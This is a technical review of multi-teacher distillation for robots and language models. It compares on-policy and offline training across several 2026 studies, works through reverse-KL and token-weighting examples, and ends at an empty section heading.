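*MESSI* (Peng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a football system that chooses the teacher by skill. The researchers trained eight teachers to control a simulated humanoid, each in its own environment. The student's input includes the active skill, the state of the body and ball, and a command such as a target direction. This input contains everything each teacher needs, so the teacher for the active skill can label any situation the student reaches. A first round of cloning left several skills much weaker.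 The student then went through four rounds of DAgger, with the same number of samples from every skill. This took about 4.4 hours on one GPU, whereas each teacher had needed 13 to 53 hours on four.

| Skill | Teacher's success | Student's success |
|---|---|---|
| Moving without the ball | 69.4% | 69.0% |
| Shooting | 79.9% | 77.9% |
| Passing | 67.6% | 63.8% |
| Heading | 22.5% | 22.7% |
| Trapping the ball | 97.5% | 95.0% |
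| Stopping and turning | 91.7% | 91.2% |
| Getting up | 99.1% | 99.0% |

Performance dropped more on dribbling, where the failure rate rose from 12.6% to 17.8%. The heading results show the limit of the method, since a student that learns from a poor teacher also performs poorly.

Routing by skill works when every situation has a clear label. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 80 kg humanoid to imitate 55,482 recorded human movements that had no such labels. They first trained a general teacher on all the movements and collected those it completed in fewer than eight of ten attempts. They then trained two more teachers on the collected movements. One had no penalties for effort or jerky control, so that it could learn fast movements. The other began in reduced gravity, so that it would not fall before learning anything about balance.

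Jiang and colleagues ran all three teachers ten times on every movement and assigned each movement to the teacher that succeeded most often, rather than deciding by hand which movements were fast and which needed balance. On a test group of balance movements, the teacher trained for speed did slightly better than the one trained for balance, 93.6% against 93.0%. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a teacher's success rate. If the true rate is 90%, the measured rate will typically be off by 9 or 10 percentage points, so some assignments between similar teachers must be due to chance.

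The student acted in simulation and learned from the teacher assigned to the current movement. It completed 94.7% of the balance movements, more than either specialist. On unfamiliar movements, a student with only the general teacher completed 98.8% of an ordinary test set and 94.6% of a harder one, while the student with three teachers completed 99.0% and 93.0%. Reinforcement learning then raised this student's score on the harder set to 94.9% but lowered its score on the balance movements to 92.6%.

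### On-policy distillation for language models

Language models use the same idea in a form that developers call multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the teacher assigned to that prompt gives its probabilities for the next token at every position in the student's answer. The usual loss at one position is the reverse KL divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_k) = Σₐ π(a | c) log [π(a | c) / π_k(a | c)],

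where c is the prompt with the student's text so far and k is the assigned teacher. Cross-entropy with the teacher's full probabilities takes the average over the teacher's choices, whereas reverse KL takes it over the student's. Both are lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, but they rank imperfect students differently.

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.495 to each of two good continuations, A and B, and 0.01 to an error, C. One imperfect student spreads its probability too widely, and another concentrates it on A.

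| Student | A | B | C | Forward cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Committed | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.66 | 0.52 |

Forward cross-entropy gives a better score to the first student, even though it makes the error 30% of the time, because the second assigns so little probability to B. Reverse KL gives a better score to the second student, which loses variety but seldom does anything the teacher would avoid. This is often the better compromise for a small student that cannot copy its teacher exactly.

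A version of the loss that needs less compute uses only the token the student wrote. It raises that token's probability if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it otherwise. Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that when this version lowers one token's probability, the scores of the others rise in proportion to the probability the student already gives them, so the score of a good alternative barely rises if the student gives it a very low probability. They also note that both versions usually treat each position separately, so neither then penalises a token for errors it leads to later in the answer.

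Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large pipeline of this kind. The company trained a general model with 250 billion parameters and developed twelve specialists, each through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its own domain. Three covered reasoning (mathematics, science and code), five covered work with tools (coding, general tool use, search and two kinds of office workspace), and four covered behaviour (following instructions, human preferences, safety and knowing when not to answer). In the final stage, each prompt went to one specialist, and the student minimised the reverse KL over all 196,608 vocabulary tokens.

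This stage used no reward for correct answers. Upstage argues that the specialists' probabilities already reflect the rewards they trained on, and accepts that the student will therefore hardly surpass them. Leaving out the reward also saves computation. Some reward methods compare several answers to the same prompt, but this method needs only one answer per prompt, so each training step can cover more prompts.

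The system kept one of the twelve teachers on the GPUs and the rest in ordinary memory, and grouped the student's answers by teacher so that it swapped teachers less often. For each position, the teacher sent the 4,096 numbers that its last layer takes as input, rather than the 196,608 probabilities computed from them.

The final model solved 70.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 15.4% for the company's previous model. The two models also differed in many other ways, including size and training data. The benchmark tables compare the final model with its predecessor and with other companies' models but not with the twelve specialists, so they do not show how much of each specialist's skill it retained.

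### When no teacher knows the situation

Another reason Upstage gives for using the full vocabulary is that the loss remains well defined even after the student has drifted into text the teacher rarely sees. The teacher's labels can still be bad, however. In mathematics experiments that Song and Zheng review, a teacher continuing a student's solution was right less often the longer the student's part was. In another study, the teacher came to favour the student's wrong answer as it was given more of the faulty reasoning. DAgger's guarantee does not protect against this, because it concerns only how well the student matches the labels. The μ in the bound is also defined relative to the teacher, and a teacher that cannot recover from anything is a poor standard to match.

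A routing rule can also leave some situations unlabelled, as it did for the football student. Each training episode used one skill from its usual starting position, so no teacher labelled the moment when the player switches from dribbling to shooting. The student scored 77.9% on ordinary shots but only 19.8% on shots straight after a dribble.

Letting the student switch skills during DAgger would have produced the missing situations, but the shooting teacher had not trained in them either. Peng and colleagues did not test the original teacher after a dribble, so it is unclear whether its labels would have been good. When they trained it further on such situations, its success after a dribble reached 54.1%, but its success with ordinary shots fell to 63.1%. Their solution was to add a small set of weights, trained by reinforcement learning and active only after a switch. This raised success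 after a dribble to 61.8% without changing ordinary shooting.

For language models, Song and Zheng describe two kinds of remedy. One is to train the teacher to continue from the student's unfinished answers, either once before distillation or repeatedly as the student changes. The other is to test the teacher on each prompt and switch to reward-based learning where it fails. The teacher's confidence is a poor substitute for this test because it did not consistently predict whether the teacher was right.

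Sometimes several teachers might be able to label a situation and it is unclear which to use, as with a mathematics problem that is easiest to solve by writing a program. Their action probabilities can be averaged, but the loss determines the kind of average. Suppose there are two possible actions, and one teacher gives the useful one a probability of 0.6 while another gives it 0.001. Minimising the sum of the two forward KL divergences gives the ordinary average, about 0.30. Minimising the sum of the two reverse KL divergences gives a normalised geometric average, about 0.04. With reverse KL, a teacher that is not competent in a situation can therefore almost rule out an action that a competent teacher favours.

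### Choosing a teacher by estimated value

Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement from Multiple Experts*, replace the fixed rule with a comparison of the teachers' returns. Let Vᵢ(s) be the return that teacher i would earn from situation s onwards. At every step, the simplest version of their method follows the teacher with the highest Vᵢ(s). They prove that, from any situation, this policy does at least as well as the best single teacher.

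To see why, let k be the best teacher in situation s, r the reward when it acts and s′ the next situation. Then

E[r + maxⱼ Vⱼ(s′)] ≥ E[r + V_k(s′)] = V_k(s) = maxⱼ Vⱼ(s).

Following teacher k for one step and then following the best available teacher is at least as good as staying with teacher k. Applying this from the last step of the episode back to the first gives the result.

The policy can still miss available reward. Suppose an episode has two decisions, each worth one point. Teacher A always gets the first right and the second wrong, and teacher B does the opposite. Both have a value of 1 at the start, so the policy may follow B, lose the first point and finish with 1. Cheng and colleagues therefore prefer to look one step ahead and choose the action with the highest expected r + maxⱼ Vⱼ(s′). Teacher A's first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 and teacher B's scores 0 + 1 = 1, so the student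 starts like A and continues like B. Looking ahead also lets the student improve on a single teacher, although they give another example in which following the best teacher does better.

Their algorithm, MAMBA, has to estimate these values. In each episode, the student plays up to a random step, and then a randomly chosen teacher finishes the episode. The teacher's rewards show how well it does from a situation the student reached. The student then learns by reinforcement learning, using the highest estimate as its baseline. On two balancing tasks, one with eight mediocre teachers and the other with four, MAMBA learned considerably faster than reinforcement learning without teachers.

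Fixed routing takes less computation and needs no reward during distillation, so it suits tasks with clear labels. Value-based choice can switch teachers when the student reaches a difficult situation that another teacher handles better. *Athena-WBC* falls between the two, because it compares the teachers' results, but only once per movement and always from the start of the movement.

Value-based choice is vulnerable to errors in the estimates, because taking the maximum favours whichever teacher they overestimate most. If three teachers are equally good and each estimate has an independent error of about 10 points, the highest estimate will be 8 or 9 points too high on average. The problem is worst in rare situations, where there are few takeovers to learn from and good advice matters most.

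### Letting the teacher take over

A takeover can also supply the labels directly. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, used this for language models that fix software bugs, a task that can take up to 80 turns of reading files, editing and running tests. The student starts, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the teacher takes over and finishes the job. The teacher's input includes everything the student did, with no indication that another model did it. In one example, the student searched for a bug for 29 turns without finding it, and the teacher then found and fixed it.

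Labelling every turn separately, as in DAgger, would be awkward here. *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer) explains that the teacher would have to process the whole history afresh for each query, and that a single suggested action cannot be checked by running the tests. Instead, the teacher takes over from the student partway through a run and finishes the repair, which the tests can check. The researchers keep only the runs that pass, which filters out many of the bad labels a teacher might give in an unfamiliar situation, and they train the student on the teacher's part alone.

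Training on a mixture of these corrected runs and complete teacher runs raised a 32-billion-parameter student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.2% to 40.0%, while training on complete teacher runs alone raised it to 36.0%. When the researchers also trained the student on its own part of each run, it reached only 31.8%. Filtering for runs that passed the tests was not enough, because some contained long loops of rereading the same files, and without a rule to remove them the score fell to 36.4%.

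Later takeovers seemed slightly better. Three training sets of equal size, with takeovers at turns 0 to 6, 7 to 15 and 16 to 30, led to scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%. The largest difference is eight problems out of 500, so chance could explain it.

The method loses DAgger's guarantee because the teacher's actions determine which situations follow the takeover. The student gets labels for the situation it had reached and for the teacher's recovery, but not for the mistakes it would have made during that recovery. The filter also removes the hardest cases. On one set of bugs, 62.3% of the runs with a takeover succeeded, but on a harder set only 12% did, so about seven out of eight runs there produced no labels.

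Lauffer and colleagues used one teacher at a time. With several, an engineer could have each teacher finish the task from the same point and keep the successful runs. This would directly test which teachers can recover from the student's mistake, but the work of collecting data would rise in proportion to the number of teachers.

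## Offline copying compared with training on the student's own behaviour

On-policy distillation takes more work than copying recordings, because the student has to act throughout training and a teacher has to supervise its actions. A fair test of whether the extra work is worthwhile gives both methods the same teachers and the same starting model. Four teams published such tests in October and November 2026, with conflicting results.

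### Two robot planners combined into one

Liu and colleagues combined two robot-planning specialists. Each is a vision-language model that takes camera images as input and calls tools, for example to locate an object, move the arm to a point or start a ready-made grasping routine. It gets feedback after every call and has up to 100 turns per episode. One specialist controls an arm at a table in the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, and the other controls a wheeled robot in RoboCasa365's simulated kitchens.

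All the students started from the same model, fine-tuned on 55,781 turns recorded from a larger planner. Each method was then allowed 3,072 episodes on the same training scenes. For offline copying, the specialists played the episodes and the student learned from the successful ones. For on-policy distillation, the student played the episodes over eight rounds, and the specialist for the robot in use scored the student's tokens. A third student also played the episodes itself, but it was trained by reinforcement learning, with each episode's success or failure as the only feedback.

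| Planner | Table tasks | Long table tasks only | Kitchen tasks | Average of table and kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.4% | 31.0% | 36.4% | 49.4% |
| Offline copying | 64.4% | 29.0% | 40.0% | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.8% | 28.5% | 46.4% | 56.1% |
| On-policy distillation | 72.9% | 41.5% | 44.8% | 58.9% |
| Separate specialists | 71.0% | 40.0% | 42.8% | 56.9% |

Offline copying did not help with the long tasks, which require several steps in sequence. Success fell from 31.0% to 29.0%, but that is only four episodes out of 200 and could be chance. The on-policy student solved 25 more of these episodes than the offline student, about 2.6 standard errors if the episodes are independent. Its lead was 3.5 points on the short object-handling tasks, 8 and 10 points on two other groups of table tasks, and 12.5 points on the long tasks. Compounding error would produce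 this pattern, although the offline student already solved 92.5% of the object-handling tasks, which left little room for a larger lead there.

The student trained by reinforcement learning did no better on the long tasks than the one trained offline, so practice in the student's own situations was not enough by itself. A specialist's scores can identify the turn that went wrong, but a single success or failure after dozens of turns does not.

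It is safer to say that the on-policy student matched both specialists than that it beat them. Liu and colleagues emphasise its leads, but these were only about 15 episodes out of 800 at the table and five out of 250 in the kitchen.

### What else differed between the students

The on-policy student made 268 updates and the offline student made 182, but the extra updates do not explain the result. After five rounds, the on-policy student had made only 173 updates and already averaged 58.5%.

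The researchers trained each student once and evaluated each version once. Over the last three rounds, the on-policy student's average went from 57.2% to 55.1% to 58.9%. The final comparison used the last round, which was its best. Its worst score in the last five rounds would still have beaten the offline student by 2.9 points.

The two students also learned from different mixtures of tasks. The offline student's data left out every failed episode, which removed 1,115 of the 3,062 usable recordings and favoured easy tasks. The on-policy student's data favoured hard tasks, because it left out scenes that the student solved in all six attempts but included those it never solved. In the tests, the table specialist solved 95.5% of the object-handling tasks and 40% of the long ones. At those rates, removing failures would keep more than twice as large a share of the object-handling recordings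 as of the long ones. The real imbalance was probably smaller, because tasks that the starting model always or never solved had already been excluded.

Some of this difference is inherent in the methods. Cross-entropy would teach the student to copy the mistakes in a failed recording, while a specialist can supply useful labels for a failed attempt by the student. But the loss functions also differed. One student was trained with cross-entropy on the specialists' tokens, and the other with reverse KL on its own tokens. The 6.7-point gap in average success therefore reflects more than distribution shift. A closer control would use the same loss and mixture of scenes for both students.

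### The teacher's limits and habits

On-policy distillation used no reward, so the specialists' skill limited what the student could learn. In the kitchen, where the specialist was weaker, the student trained by reinforcement learning finished only four episodes ahead of the distilled one, but it had also led in each of the previous three rounds. At the table, where the specialist was stronger, the distilled student finished 7.1 points ahead.

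The student can score higher than the specialist, and Liu and colleagues suggest that skills can transfer from one robot to the other. They also cite concurrent work on flow-based robot controllers, which generate continuous motions from random noise. In that work, the students distilled from several teachers still performed worse than the individual specialists.

The student also learned from its teacher to end episodes before completing the task. At the table, the starting model did this in 1.0% of episodes, the specialist in 3.9% and the distilled student in 6.8%. These episodes made up about 13% of the specialist's failures and 25% of the student's. The student usually stopped late, at a median of turn 78 of 100 in the 43 cases with saved logs. The other planners failed 62.8% of the time on the same scenes, so many of the scenes were hard, but not all were impossible. Offline copying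 could hardly have passed on this behaviour, because it used only recordings that ended in success.

### Tuning each method separately

*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between offline and on-policy training. The experiments used four language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and two groups of three specialist teachers. The mixed group covered mathematics, instruction-following and database queries. The agent group covered household tasks in a text-based world, online shopping and database queries, all of which take several turns. Each specialist was the student's starting model, trained further with reinforcement learning.

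The researchers compared four ways to train the student. Fine-tuning trained it on the teachers' recorded tokens, and a variant trained it on the teachers' full probability distributions at the same positions. In a hybrid method, the student wrote each answer itself, but the conversation before it came from a teacher's recording. In the fully on-policy method, the student also acted in the environment. All four methods used the same prompts, each with a successful teacher recording. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method, model and group, and repeated each final run with three random seeds.

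The table shows averages over the eight combinations of model and group, except for the costs, which are for the largest model.

| Training method | Share of the specialists' gain recovered | Change on other tasks, in points | GPU-hours, mixed group | GPU-hours, agent group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on recorded tokens | 97.0% | −3.6 | 26 | 18 |
| Full probabilities on recordings | 97.0% | −4.0 | 52 | 26 |
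| Hybrid | 96.6% | −3.3 | 161 | 356 |
| On-policy distillation | 97.4% | −2.5 | 383 | 416 |

On-policy distillation recovered more than fine-tuning did in four of the eight combinations and less in the other four. On tasks outside the specialists' domains, it did better than fine-tuning in six of the eight.

Training on the student's own behaviour took 15 times as many GPU-hours as offline fine-tuning in the mixed group and 23 times as many in the agent group. These ratios exclude the time needed to record the teachers, about 14 GPU-hours for the mixed group and 45 for the agent group. Including it lowers the ratios to roughly 10 and 7 for a single training run. The ratios rise again with more runs, because every offline run can reuse the same recordings.

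Xie and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why offline training can keep up. Let L be the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions over whole episodes. In one direction, L is the offline loss with the teacher's full probabilities, added up over an episode. In the other direction, it is the on-policy loss. Either way,

|teacher's success rate − student's success rate| ≤ √(L/2).

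If L is 0.02, the success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points, whichever method achieved that loss. A student with the same design and starting point as a teacher can in principle bring either loss to zero on that teacher's tasks. But the bound explains little about the measured scores, because an average loss of 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens gives L = 10, which puts the limit above 100 percentage points.

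The results of offline training depended heavily on the learning rate and the choice of recordings. For the largest model, the learning rate changed the fine-tuned student's validation score by up to 11.3 points. Removing unsuccessful recordings raised this student's recovery by 6.5 percentage points in the mixed group and 7.0 in the agent group, but raised the hybrid and on-policy students' recovery by only 0.5 to 1.6 points.

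These findings cast doubt on Liu and colleagues' offline result. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for both students. This is within the range that Xie and colleagues selected for on-policy training, but Xie and colleagues' best rates for fine-tuning were 2 to 20 times as high. Xie and colleagues also trained for up to five passes through the recordings, compared with one pass for the robot planner. The models and tasks differ, so this does not prove that the offline planner was undertrained, but undertraining is a plausible reason for its small improvement.

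### Four published comparisons repeated

Xie and colleagues also repeated four earlier comparisons, from the papers that introduced Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD. They tuned the learning rate for both sides of each comparison and trained the offline student on recordings of the teacher's successful attempts.

| Comparison | Task | Published on-policy lead | Lead after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
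| Open-MOPD | Mathematics, code and instruction-following | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | School mathematics | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | Household tasks in text | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | Mathematics with a programming tool | 6.0 | 0.1 |

The largest change was in TCOD, where the training software by default taught the offline student only the last message of each conversation. When Xie and colleagues trained the student on every action, it scored 65.7% even before tuning, compared with 28.8% in the published study. This difference had little to do with distribution shift.

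In Open-MOPD, the published offline student was trained on other models' unfiltered answers instead of the specialists' own. Tuning alone raised the reproduced score only from 23.8 to 25.1. Switching to the specialists' successful answers and training for longer raised it to 32.1, close to the on-policy score of 32.6. The original study also had a baseline trained on filtered answers, but Xie and colleagues did not use it as their reference, so the published lead of 5.5 points is not the study's strictest comparison.

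Filtering did not always help. In SKD it lowered the score by 0.8 points, perhaps because problems without a correct answer were dropped and not replaced. The four repeated comparisons also have weaknesses. In three of them, the researchers chose settings using the same benchmarks they reported. Only Open-MOPD had several teachers, while the other three each copied one larger teacher into a smaller student.

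### Changing only the source of the answers

*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to isolating distribution shift. It used five specialists, all based on the same vision-language model, covering science and mathematics, general questions about images, documents, locating items on a screen, and spatial understanding for robots. The student started as an equal-weight merge of all five.

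This student was then trained in two separate runs, with the same 25,600 queries in the same order, the same teachers and the same reverse KL loss over the full vocabulary. In one run the student wrote the answers, and in the other the teachers had written them in advance. The average score rose from 67.6 to 69.8 with the student's answers and to 68.6 with the teachers'. Using the best specialist for each domain would give an average of 70.9.

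The difference of 1.2 points is small but probably real. Scoring the same model again changed the average by at most 0.1, and two runs of a similar experiment with different random seeds differed by 0.04. In science and mathematics, where answers averaged about 1,700 tokens, training on the student's own answers led by 2.3 points. It made no clear difference in locating items on a screen, where answers were about 90 tokens long. This fits the idea that errors build up over a long answer, though in the domains between these two, the size of the lead did not consistently follow answer length.

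The experiment may still have put the offline student at a disadvantage. The experiment used every query, so any wrong teacher answers stayed in the data. Both runs used the same learning rate. The on-policy run also had a technique that made the student use the same internal modules in training as when it wrote the answer.

The loss functions also differed in the robot study, and related experiments help to interpret its results. When the student wrote the answers, forward KL reached 69.4 and reverse KL 69.8, so the direction of the loss mattered less than who wrote the answers. The amount of information from the teacher mattered more than the direction. In a second implementation of the method, a student that learned only from the teacher's score for each token it wrote reached 68.1, while one that learned from the full probabilities reached 69.4. On-policy training with only these scores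 did no better than offline training with full probabilities. Liu and colleagues' on-policy student also learned only from scores for the tokens it wrote, so it did well despite the weaker supervision.

Chang and colleagues also looked at whether a low loss on the teachers' answers predicts a good model. Adjusting each specialist's weight in the merge reduced this loss from 0.73 to 0.44, but the average benchmark score fell from 67.6 to 66.9. They attribute the mismatch to the difference between the teachers' answers and the model's own. That can only be part of the explanation, because a similar mismatch appeared with the student's own answers. Between updates 50 and 200 of on-policy training, the loss fell from 0.105 to 0.049, while the average score went from 69.8 to 69.4.

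### Specialists far from the student

In experiments by Liang and colleagues, offline copying recovered at most 24.2% of the specialists' gain. They attributed this poor result to the distance between the specialists and the student. But plain on-policy distillation recovered only 30.0%, and its average benchmark score was 0.2 points above the best offline result.

That small lead combines large differences in both directions. On multi-turn business tasks with tools, the plain on-policy student scored 69.3, below both the better offline student (73.2) and the starting model (72.9). On general reasoning, it scored 75.9, above both the offline student (73.5) and the starting model (75.3).

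Liang and colleagues' complete method recovered 97.0%. It starts from a merge of the student and all the specialists, trains mainly on queries that a specialist handles better than the student, and gives every teacher equal weight. A frozen copy of the merged model serves as an extra teacher to protect existing skills, and a short final stage targets whatever still lags. They did not report results for an offline student with the same improvements, so it is unclear how much of the 97.0% depends on training on the student's own answers.

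The measure of closeness was the overlap between the student's and the specialist's 32 most likely next tokens at each point in the student's text. This overlap ranged from 69% in general reasoning to 86% in perception. When it is low, the teacher mostly favours tokens that the student would rarely generate, so its predictions are harder for the student to learn from. Merging beforehand raised the overlap by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

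However, a large distance between student and teacher does not always favour on-policy training. Xie and colleagues also trained their smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on specialists with 8 billion.

| Training method | Gain recovered, mixed group | Gain recovered, agent group | Change on other tasks, mixed group | Change on other tasks, agent group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on recorded tokens | 92.5% | 99.3% | −9.2 | −14.8 |
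| On-policy distillation | 77.4% | 73.3% | −2.3 | −3.3 |

Offline fine-tuning was far better at the specialists' own tasks but did much more damage elsewhere. The difference in loss may explain this. Cross-entropy trains the student on a teacher's solutions even when they are unfamiliar, while reverse KL gives it little practice in solutions it almost never begins, which may also protect its other skills. An engineer who needs only the specialists' tasks might therefore choose offline copying here, but might not if the model's general abilities also need to be preserved.

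### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the scale. The table shows how much of the gap between the starting model and the specialists each student closed. For Xie and colleagues, the percentages are averages for specialists the same size as the student, and the gaps are for their four-billion-parameter model.

| Study | Gap in points | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
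| Liu and colleagues | 7.5 | 37% | 127% |
| Chang and colleagues | 3.3 | about 30% | 67% |
| Liang and colleagues, plain methods | 3.6 | 24% | 30% |
| Xie and colleagues | 9 (mixed), 53 (agent) | 97% | 97% |

An on-policy lead of 1.2 points, as in the vision-language experiment, closes over a third of a 3.3-point gap but only about 2% of a 53-point gap. Xie and colleagues could easily have missed a lead of that size in their agent group. In their mixed group, the same lead would have added about 13 percentage points of recovery, and they found no difference close to that, so the size of the gap is not the whole explanation.

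Tuning and filtering are more plausible explanations for the studies' different results. The study that searched for a learning rate for each method and removed failed recordings found no consistent difference between the methods. The robot study removed failures but used one learning rate for both students, and the vision-language experiment neither tuned the learning rate for each method nor removed failures. Retraining Liu and colleagues' offline planner on the existing recordings, at several higher learning rates and for more passes, would be a useful check and would need no new teacher episodes.

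Filtering may also work less well when the teachers often fail. For the four-billion-parameter model, the agent specialists solved roughly 80% of their test tasks, so most tasks probably had a successful recording. The robot specialist solved only 40% of the long tasks, so successful recordings must have been scarcer. An on-policy student can learn from a task its teacher cannot finish, as long as the teacher's advice along the way is sound. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, including prompts without a successful recording gave on-policy training no benefit, but there were few such prompts.

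The horizon affects the results within some studies but does not explain the differences between studies. On-policy training had its largest advantage over offline training on the longest robot tasks and on the longest answers in the vision-language experiment. But it had no consistent advantage in Xie and colleagues' agent group, where every task takes several turns, and it did worse than offline training on Liang and colleagues' agent tasks.

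The quality of the starting model strongly affects on-policy training because the student generates its own training data. When Chang and colleagues started on-policy training from the original model instead of the merged one, the student's score rose from 58.1 to 66.5 after 50 updates, 3.3 points below the student that started from the merged model. In another experiment, with four specialists, the student that started from the original model increasingly wrote answers that never ended. After 200 updates, 53% of its answers on a diagram benchmark hit the length limit, compared with 0.4% for the student that started from the merged model.

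But a student can start with almost no skill and still learn through on-policy distillation. Xie and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model initially completed 1.6% of the shopping tasks. On-policy distillation raised this to 78.0%, and fine-tuning raised it to 75.2%, while the specialist completed 79.6%. Chang and colleagues did not train an offline student from their weaker starting point, so their results do not show whether offline copying works better for a student that starts out weak.

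## Fitting several teachers into one network

A student can copy some teachers badly even when its data covers every situation it will meet and the teachers never contradict one another. The mixture formula implies that a large enough network, trained for long enough, would reproduce each teacher on its own task, however unequal their shares of the data. Real students have a limited number of weights and training steps, and using more of them to fit one teacher can leave fewer for the others.

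### What a 90:10 split does to the loss

Suppose teacher A supplies 90% of the training tokens and teacher B supplies 10%. If the loss is an average over tokens, it is

L = 0.9 · L_A + 0.1 · L_B,

where L_A and L_B are the average losses on each teacher's records. This average can rank two students in a way that few users would accept:

| Student | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average over tokens | Average over tasks |
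|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.280 | 0.600 |
| Second | 0.15 | 1.40 | 0.275 | 0.775 |

The second student is slightly better at A's task and much worse at B's, but its average loss per token is lower. Giving the two tasks equal weight reverses the ranking. The engineer does this by multiplying the loss on each of A's tokens by 0.5/0.9 (about 0.56) and on each of B's by 0.5/0.1 (5), so a token from B counts nine times as much as one from A. Reweighting adds no information about B's task. If all tokens are equally noisy, the reweighted average is as noisy as a plain average over 36% as many tokens.

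The right correction depends on where the imbalance comes from. If both teachers supply the same number of answers but A's are nine times as long, averaging within each answer first is enough. If A supplies nine times as many answers of the same length, averaging within answers does not correct the imbalance, and the engineer has to weight by task.

An unequal split also makes interference between the tasks more harmful. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared weights. A small training step of size η changes B's loss by about

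−η · (0.9 · g_A·g_B + 0.1 · ‖g_B‖²).

If the gradients have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is c, B's loss rises whenever c is below −1/9, so a mild conflict is enough to make the student worse at B's task. With equal weights, no conflict can raise B's loss if the gradients are equally long, but one still could if A's gradient is much longer.

Reweighting cannot make up for a lack of capacity. For example, a student with a single parameter θ might have a loss of (θ − 1)² on A and (θ + 1)² on B. With the 90:10 split, training settles at θ = 0.8, with a loss of 0.04 on A and 3.24 on B. With equal weights, it settles at θ = 0, with a loss of 1 on each. A student with a separate parameter for each task can bring both losses to zero, whatever the split.

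### From Atari games to general-purpose agents

In a 2015 study of Atari games, Rusu and colleagues tested how network size affects a student's score. They first trained separate students for each of ten games. Students with about 25%, 7% and 4% of the teacher's parameters averaged 108%, 102% and 84% of the teacher's score. A single student for all ten games, with about four times as many parameters as one teacher, averaged 89% of the teachers' scores. It had a separate output layer for each game, so it was always clear which teacher to imitate.

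In the same year, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov published *Actor-Mimic*, in which one network the size of a single expert learned eight Atari games and came close to the experts on most of them. They got the best results when the student chose the actions during training, as in on-policy distillation.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) applied plain behaviour cloning on a much larger scale. It trained Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling simulated robots, stacking blocks with a real arm and captioning images. Control tasks made up about 85% of the training mixture, and most of their data came from specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 tasks. Half is a lenient threshold, and the count doesn't show how much skill Gato lost on each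 task.

Larger language models have since overtaken these systems, and developers now often combine specialists by on-policy distillation, as Ma and colleagues do. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers this way. Kimi K3 learned from nine, which its developers defined by subject and reasoning effort.

### When short answers hardly count

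Gao and colleagues investigated why such students fall short of their teachers. They trained three specialists, in mathematics, programming and instruction-following, from one language model with three billion parameters. The student started from the same model, and each prompt went to the specialist for its task. The student recovered only 35.6% of the specialists' gain. Three separate students, each with one teacher, together recovered 88.0%, so most of the loss came from combining the tasks.

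The student did worst at following instructions. This domain supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 in the other two domains. Raising its share of tokens to a third by sampling alone would have required 33.6 times as many instruction-following prompts. The researchers instead multiplied the loss on each instruction-following token by about 33 and the loss on each of the other tokens by about 0.7.

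Equal token shares did not keep the training balanced for long. The size of an update also depends on how far the student still is from its teacher, and the student approached the instruction-following teacher fastest. Within 25 steps, that domain's estimated share of the total update fell from 49% to about 9%. To correct this, the researchers first gave more weight to the domains with small remaining differences, but the instruction-following weight more than tripled and training collapsed at step 74. They then gave more weight to the domains where the student was still far from its teacher.

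A third change was to recalculate the student's probabilities before every update when the student made four updates on each batch of answers, because the old probabilities no longer described the current student.

| Training | Instruction-following score | Average of three domains | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.5 | 25.7 | 0% |
| Plain distillation | 43.6 | 28.1 | 36% |
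| Equal token shares | 47.5 | 29.2 | 53% |
| Equal shares, then more weight for larger gaps | 49.5 | 29.9 | 64% |
| Plain distillation, four updates per larger batch | 46.5 | 29.3 | 54% |
| All three changes, four updates per larger batch | 49.6 | 31.2 | 83% |
| Separate specialists | 51.1 | 32.4 | 100% |

The headline improvement in recovery, from 36% to 83%, is between students with different batch settings. With the same settings, the three changes still raised recovery from 54% to 83%. The instruction-following scores use only one answer per prompt, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

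Gao and colleagues also tested whether conflict between teachers was the main problem. They had all three teachers score the same tokens and found that the highest probability was more than e (about 2.7) times the lowest on only 0.62% of them. Removing the most disputed 1%, 5% or 20% of tokens from the loss lowered the average score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. These results are good evidence against widespread disagreement over tokens, but they do not rule out interference in the weights. Even if two teachers agree on every token of a maths answer, the gradient from that answer can damage what the student has learned about following instructions.

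Methods that act on the gradients have yet to show a clear benefit. Song and Zheng describe one that limits each update so that it should not raise any domain's loss on the current batch. In a test that combined medical and general skills, its results did not differ significantly from those of ordinary distillation after statistical correction for multiple comparisons.

### One token that decides the whole answer

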